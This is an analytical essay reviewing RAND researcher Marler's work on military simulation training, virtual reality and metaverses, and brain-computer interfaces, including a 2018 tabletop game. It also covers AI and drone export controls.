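Two later reports concern organization more than teaching. In *Accelerating the Transfer of Training Technologies*, Yonekura, Toukan, Marler and colleagues (2024) used six cases to study what helps or hinders the Department of the Air Force in adopting new training technology. A 2025 report on Marler's publication list recommends who should be responsible for the Space Force's test and training infrastructure, meaning the ranges, simulators and networks used for both. A separate RAND study of the Space Force's training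 command found that the office for this infrastructure had a split organizational alignment. DefenseScoop's *OTTI* reports that the service set up a $981 million contract arrangement to develop the infrastructure.

### When a book is enough

In a May 2022 Defense News commentary, Marler argued that enthusiasm for virtual reality could lead the Defense Department to buy technology for its appeal instead of its practical value. He wrote that sometimes the best and cheapest training tool "may just be a book", and that industry tends to push new products when users should be asking for what they need.

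He proposed that the department first define what a technology can do, then break missions into tasks and skills to see where it would help. Practicing difficult flight maneuvers may require a full-motion simulator or a real aircraft, for example, but learning basic preflight checks does not. He also proposed that the department work out where the technology fits in existing courses and test whether people who train with it do better on the job. The commentary largely applies the reasoning of the LVC framework, which his team had shared with the Air Force in February 2021, and adds no new evidence.

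In an article in War Room, an Army War College publication, retired Army colonel Heath Niemi argues strongly for much wider use of virtual training. The article seems to date from about 2018. Sending one unit to the National Training Center in California cost more than $25 million in 2014, excluding the center's fixed costs. Rotations at the Army's training centers do not include jungle, urban or over-water operations, and joint task forces rarely train together before they fight. Niemi also points out that live exercises, too, only approximate war. He would judge every kind of training by how realistic it is per dollar and by the risk that its remaining differences from reality create.

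According to RAND's *Air Force Readiness Assessment*, senior Air Force leaders also wanted more simulators and more training that links crews in different places. Unit commanders have to report their readiness for threats they can rarely or never train against, according to the same report. Air & Space Forces Magazine adds that some of these threats might be impossible to recreate in the real world.

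Marler accepts many of these benefits, including cheap repetition, safe practice of dangerous tasks and exercises that connect distant units. He and Niemi disagree more clearly about equipment. Niemi calls full-motion aircraft simulators antiquated and would replace them with networked virtual reality, whereas Marler thinks some maneuvers may still require them. The Army study supports Niemi's view for unit coordination skills, but it did not cover learning to handle an aircraft.

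Marler's demand for validation is hardest to satisfy where simulators are most useful. If live training cannot recreate a threat, crews can find out only in war whether simulator practice has prepared them for it. Waiting for proof would be unwise, since the alternative may be no practice at all. Marler's caution is more persuasive for routine tasks that people can already learn cheaply.

### Virtual reality and the metaverse

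A year before the Defense News commentary, Marler had promoted the technology more eagerly. In *China Is Organizing the VR Industry* (2021), published in The National Interest, he and William Shumate, an assistant policy researcher at RAND, argued that the United States was doing too little to organize and stimulate its virtual reality industry, while China treated the technology as central. They said adoption was low partly because consumers didn't know what virtual reality could do outside entertainment, and noted that analysts had once underestimated Facebook and Google.

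The comparison is weak because it uses two companies that succeeded, and many products that began as entertainment have remained entertainment. Low adoption may also mean that people understand virtual reality and have little use for it. Marler's 2022 commentary gives more weight to that possibility and mentions discussions of the metaverse as a source of hype. A metaverse is a persistent virtual environment that many users can revisit and where they can own things.

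A RAND paper on Marler's list, partly funded by the Department of Homeland Security, considered what metaverses might mean for the department. According to The Sociable's *DHS to face threats, opportunities while monitoring users in the metaverse* (2023), possible uses included training, disaster preparation and monitoring public discussion for threats, while the dangers included harassment, terrorist recruitment and false information, which would be harder to trace when people speak instead of write. The RAND team called for legal and ethical reviews of any data the department collected. It also found that almost all the characteristics of metaverses were relevant to most of the department's six missions, a result too broad to help the department much in setting priorities.

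In *Metaverse*, a 2024 article he wrote alone for *The Air Power Journal*, Marler proposed that metaverses might become a new domain of warfare and that virtual fighting could have real consequences. He argued that whoever realized this potential first might gain an advantage. His publication list also includes a RAND report from the same year on hype around new technologies.

The US military treats land, sea, air, space and cyberspace as domains. A metaverse runs on servers and networks, so an attack on it would normally count as a cyberspace operation. To be a separate domain, a metaverse would have to contain something valuable that an enemy could reach only from inside. For example, if officers ran a campaign from a shared virtual headquarters, an impostor there could do great harm, but that would still resemble other kinds of deception over a network.

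Developments so far give the proposal little support. Companies had begun to retreat from the metaverse before the article appeared, and Microsoft closed AltspaceVR, its social virtual reality platform, in March 2023. The Space Force is investing heavily in infrastructure for testing and training, not for fighting in a virtual world. Marler's article also makes a more modest claim, that features of metaverses could support operations across the existing domains. This is more plausible because it requires only the kind of shared simulations the services already want for training.

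## Human-machine teaming, brain-computer interfaces and AI policy

While studying how to train troops on simulators, Marler also wrote about the machines they might one day fight alongside. *Reflections on the Future of Warfare and Implications for Personnel Policies* (2019) considered what new military technology would mean for the people the Defense Department recruits and trains. John Winkler was the lead author, with Marler, Marek Posard, Raphael Cohen and Meagan Smith as coauthors. They took their themes from a one-day workshop of defense experts in 2017 and acknowledged that their selection was subjective.

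In the chapter on technology, Winkler and colleagues expected the military to use AI mainly to analyze large amounts of data and automate decisions. They reported that most researchers thought AI with the full range of human intelligence was several decades away, a forecast that now looks much too cautious. They also expected autonomous systems to speed up combat. Military writers describe decisions in battle as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and the team thought machines might eventually complete this loop too fast for people to follow.

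Much of the Defense Department's planning at the time relied on human-machine teaming, in which people and automated systems share a task and each does the part it does better. For example, a pilot might direct an uncrewed jet by voice. Winkler and colleagues thought people would contribute judgment and creativity, while machines would contribute speed and precision. But even precision can be a fault, because an aircraft that always lands on exactly the same spot on a ship can cause structural problems. A workshop speaker gave the example of reprogramming an autonomous vehicle to be "more error prone like humans". The team left open how much control people should keep, which they thought would depend on the task.

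They also expected automation to create more jobs than it displaced, though workers would need new skills. RAND's list of Marler's publications includes two 2020 studies on preparing a workforce for advanced manufacturing with robots.

### Connecting brains to machines

Connecting machines directly to the brain is one way to work with those that act faster than a person can read a screen and press a button. *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels, 2020) examined whether the US military could use such connections in combat. Anika Binnendijk is a political scientist, and Elizabeth Bartels specializes in games for policy analysis. RAND funded the study from gifts and its own income, without a military sponsor, as part of an initiative on security in 2040.

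A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a direct communication path between a brain and an external device, and information can flow both ways. Some systems use electrodes implanted in the brain. These give clear signals, but the surgery can cause bleeding or infection, and most of the sensors available in 2020 lasted only two to five years. Other systems pick up signals from outside the skull, which muffles them. In both cases, software must interpret the signals, and it needs regular recalibration because the neurons shift relative to the electrodes and change their firing patterns.

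A paralyzed woman with a brain implant had already operated an F-35 fighter simulator using only her thoughts. At the University of Washington, researchers read one person's brain signals, sent them over the internet, and used magnetic stimulation to trigger a movement in a second person, who was playing a simple video game. The messages were basic, such as "move left".

Binnendijk and colleagues assumed that human-machine teaming would play a major role in future combat and that brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) might make it work better. They cite a 2017 commentary that Marler wrote alone for RealClearDefense to support the idea that teaming should use American troops' critical thinking and creativity. The study did not test its assumption about future combat, and much of the military need for BCIs would disappear if soldiers never had to supervise many machines at once.

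### A toolbox for future soldiers

It is easier to list what a new technology can do than to find out whether anyone would use it. The team's method for connecting the two had six steps:

1. Review the research and talk to specialists to identify the main areas of work.
2. Ask military experts how troops might use each one.
3. Combine the answers into a preliminary judgment of whether BCIs could be valuable, and how.
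4. Derive a "toolbox" of capabilities that future troops might have.
5. Try out the toolbox in a tabletop exercise, a structured discussion game in which experts make decisions in a set scenario.
6. Throughout the process, look for technological, institutional, legal and ethical risks and for ways to reduce them.

Marler's later framework for training aircrews also breaks missions into parts before identifying which tools would help. The BCI team hoped others would reuse the six steps for other emerging technologies.

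The report's text describes six capabilities, but the game had seven because the team treated mental and physical performance enhancement as separate capabilities.

| Tool | Nearer-term examples | Longer-term examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human-machine decision-making | Faster and more accurate targeting | AI systems that draw on a person's brain activity |
| Direct control of machines | Basic commands to a drone or robot | Complex maneuvers despite distractions |
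| Communication between people | Basic commands without speech | Sharing complex strategies with headquarters |
| Monitoring | Tracking a squad's stress and workload | Sensing an enemy's emotional state |
| Mental enhancement | Better focus, less stress | Finer control of emotions |
| Physical enhancement | Greater strength, sharper senses | Blocking pain |
| Training | Better retention, individual lessons | Implanted knowledge |

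The team placed these on a timeline from 2030 to 2050 to support the game, without assessing how mature each technology was.

### The game of July 2018

The game lasted one day. A small group of players represented US forces in two urban missions, and two RAND analysts played the enemy. Some of the players on the US side had expertise in neuroscience or military technology, and others had military experience.

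Each player received three poker chips for every tool. After hearing about a mission, the group discussed what it would require in six areas: command, intelligence, firepower, movement, protection and supply. For each area, players could put down chips for their first and second choices of tool, or leave the space empty and rely on traditional methods. They then compared their choices, and the RAND analysts explained how an enemy might exploit them.

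In one mission, the players had to clear a building. They saw this mainly as an information problem, since soldiers in different rooms can't easily see or hear one another. One player said a leader would "need to know who is really scared, or dead" without taking the time to talk. The players were less interested in robots. Many with operational experience expected a human with a rifle to do the shooting, because the task required judgment and accountability.

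The other mission was an ambush with a wounded soldier, set in a future with drone swarms and autonomous weapons. Here the players cared more about controlling several machines at once and about medical care. One suggested that a BCI could transfer a surgeon's expertise to any combat medic.

Over the two missions, players most often chose human-machine decision-making, direct control of machines and physical enhancement. They rarely chose mental enhancement or training. Binnendijk and colleagues suggest that the short missions may have made long-term matters such as training seem less pressing.

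Brain-to-brain communication seemed to have the greatest potential to change combat, though it was not among the three favorites. A team clearing a building could coordinate silently, with each member aware of what the others knew. However, a basic version would offer little that a radio doesn't, and the full version might not exist even by 2040.

The brain-computer link also seemed the most dangerous tool. An enemy might jam or intercept its weak signals, and a hacker might one day use it to spread confusion or trigger unintended actions. Shielding in a helmet could block jamming, but it would add weight and could restrict the wearer's view. Within the army, a general with access to soldiers' thoughts might bypass the squad leader, who has spent months getting to know them. Much would depend on whether soldiers could switch the link off.

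### What the game can support

Binnendijk and colleagues concluded that BCIs "can likely be useful" in future operations, even for infantry. They deliberately chose a hard case, infantry in cities, because cities reduce the advantage of better technology and the team expected infantry to be the most skeptical users. If BCIs helped there, they would probably help in easier settings too.

This reasoning works only if BCIs could easily have failed the test, and the rules made failure unlikely. Players could choose a tool without accepting any drawback, such as expense, surgery or extra weight. The limit on chips also spread out their choices. Each player had twelve spaces, two in each of six areas, and could use each tool only three times, so filling every space required at least four of the seven tools. The finding that players used every tool more than once is therefore less impressive. In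 the building mission, players also compared future BCIs with 2018 equipment.

A more basic difficulty is that the tools did not exist, and one player complained that some of them were too vague to judge. The value of a real device for controlling a drone swarm would depend on how reliably it worked under fire, which nobody in the room could know. Binnendijk and colleagues say that the insights of a single game "should not be overstated". The game is better evidence of what soldiers might want or fear from a BCI than of whether one would help them win.

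The four recommendations are more cautious than the conclusion. The team wanted the government to run more games, covering other kinds of combat, so that both soldiers' needs and technical opportunities would guide research. To build trust, the team recommended that the military begin with medical uses, devices that need no surgery, and troops who already rely heavily on machines. It also recommended that the military draw on private companies' research and design its other new systems with BCIs in mind. Finally, it called for planning for consent, privacy and the care of veterans, with department-wide oversight and possibly a channel outside the chain of command for soldiers who object to unethical uses.

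### Could BCIs let people keep pace?

The boldest idea in the report by Binnendijk and colleagues is that BCIs may be the only way for people to take an effective part in battlefield decisions if AI makes combat too fast for human decision-making. Some American scholars call this hypothesis hyperwar, and some Chinese scholars call it a battlefield singularity.

So far, the condition does not seem to hold. The US military's AI systems are still mostly narrow applications that help people process data, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (August 2026). Drones cannot yet consistently carry out missions on complex battlefields without human control, according to GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, though advances in AI may change that.

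Even if combat becomes that fast, a BCI might not help enough. Suppose an operator needs half a second to read a warning, two seconds to decide whether the target is hostile, and half a second to press a button. A perfect BCI that eliminated the reading and the pressing would cut the total from three seconds to two. The operator would then take 40 times as long as a machine that reacts in a twentieth of a second, down from 60 times as long.

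To close the gap, the BCI would have to speed up the thinking as well. Binnendijk and colleagues cite laboratory evidence that BCIs may improve the speed and accuracy of decisions. They also describe "cortically coupled" AI, in which a computer senses and directly uses a person's brain state. It might, for instance, detect that someone has recognized a tank before that person reports it. But recognizing a tank is only part of deciding whether to destroy it, and the team doubted that decisions at the necessary speed would allow moral judgment. If they are right, a BCI could keep a person involved without giving that person meaningful control.

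Commanders can also keep people in charge of autonomous weapons by deciding in advance what the weapons may attack, where and for how long. These limits may not suit unexpected situations, but they don't require anyone to think at machine speed. BCIs seem more promising for slower work, such as directing several drones while keeping both hands free.

### Ethical questions and later progress

When the report appeared in August 2020, Marler told Breaking Defense that BCI "is not just science fiction" and had viable practical uses, but needed much more work before it became mainstream. He also said that predicting the future of emerging technologies was impossible.

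Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, told the same publication that BCIs combine technology ethics with traditional bioethics, a combination that industry and regulators had not handled well. Jonathan Moreno, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, asked whether soldiers would have to give up their devices when they left the service, and how that might affect them. Neither argued that the military should abandon the research.

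Binnendijk and colleagues had anticipated Moreno's concern. They warned that losing "superhuman" abilities might cause psychological harm for which the government would be responsible. They also asked whether soldiers can freely consent to a risky device when their superiors want them to have it, and whether a soldier could refuse an illegal order that came through a brain implant.

These questions are still mostly about the future. Researchers who had developed a way for one person to control a swarm of drones thought the military could use it within five to ten years. More than six years after the report, BCIs remain largely at the clinical stage. They have helped a paralyzed man stand, walk and climb stairs, and a healthy person has used one to control several drones. The US, Chinese and Russian armed forces are interested in the technology. In a brief that lists the RAND report among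 its references, GAO, the US Congress's watchdog agency, warns that cyberattacks could expose brain data or interfere with a device.

Marler was interested in genetic enhancement as well as BCIs. At the 2017 workshop, one participant described a Chinese dog genetically modified to have twice the normal muscle mass, and asked whether the US military would accept a recruit with the same change. Winkler and colleagues urged policymakers to settle such questions early and worried that the United States was not protecting genetic data adequately. Marler's later publications include *Machine Learning and gene editing at the helm of a societal evolution* (2023), which links genetics with AI.

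The BCI team also noticed that research on combat uses was driven mostly by technical advances, with little demand from troops. Marler made a similar complaint about virtual reality in his Defense News commentary, and RAND devoted a 2024 report to hype, *Understanding and Measuring Hype Around Emergent Technologies*.

### Export controls on AI and drones

Marler co-wrote a February 2026 RAND report on how export controls apply to AI and uncrewed aircraft. Governments use these controls to decide which technologies companies may sell abroad, and to whom. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers many of them.

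According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the report, *Export Controls on Artificial Intelligence and Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2026), Marler and his co-authors found that the controls were lagging behind the technology and that the United States no longer had a monopoly on it. Overly strict controls could therefore weaken American industry and drive partner countries toward Chinese alternatives. For example, an ally that can't buy an American drone may buy a Chinese one, leaving the American manufacturer with less money to develop a better model.

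RAND had made this argument before. An earlier report found that limits on US drone exports had left a gap in the market that China and Russia filled, especially in the Middle East, according to C4ISRNET's *Strict export regulations may be costing US industry billions in foreign sales*. More recently, McKenzie Cromer (2026) reported in the online journal Just Security that India is hedging against heavy reliance on American technology because the United States has moved away from a rules-based system. If so, partners need export controls to be stable as well as lenient.

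Marler and his co-authors recommended that regulators focus less on widely available hardware and more on specialized data for training military AI. They also called for more money and technical expertise for the Bureau of Industry and Security.

One argument for controlling data is that a drone may lose its radio link in combat and have to run its AI on board. GovAI points out that this requires small models, which may not need the powerful chips that export controls usually target. Good training data, such as thousands of aerial images of camouflaged vehicles, could be harder to replace. But data is easy to copy, regulators would have to distinguish military from civilian data, and a country at war can collect its own.

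Others want existing controls on AI hardware enforced more strictly. Lawfare's *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence* (2025) argues that the United States punishes violations after the fact when it should be preventing smuggling and the use of shell companies. Access to computing power matters because AI has a growing role in military and cyber operations. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026), by another RAND researcher, Sytsma, concludes that export controls can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently. A delay could still be valuable if it gave the United States time to prepare defenses.

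AI chips and drones probably need different export controls. Few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so strict controls on those chips can slow a rival down. Many countries sell drones, so a strict American rule may do little except send buyers to other suppliers. Both sides of the argument have reason to want a better-funded Bureau of Industry and Security, since weak enforcement undermines any set of rules.

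The government was already loosening its drone export controls when the RAND report appeared. A January 2026 rule eased exports to lower-risk destinations, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Drone Export Controls to Bolster Defense Industrial Base*. An August rule went further, partly because buyers could get similar products elsewhere, according to Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*. The White House announced tariffs of up to 100 percent on imported drones the same day, according to DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026).
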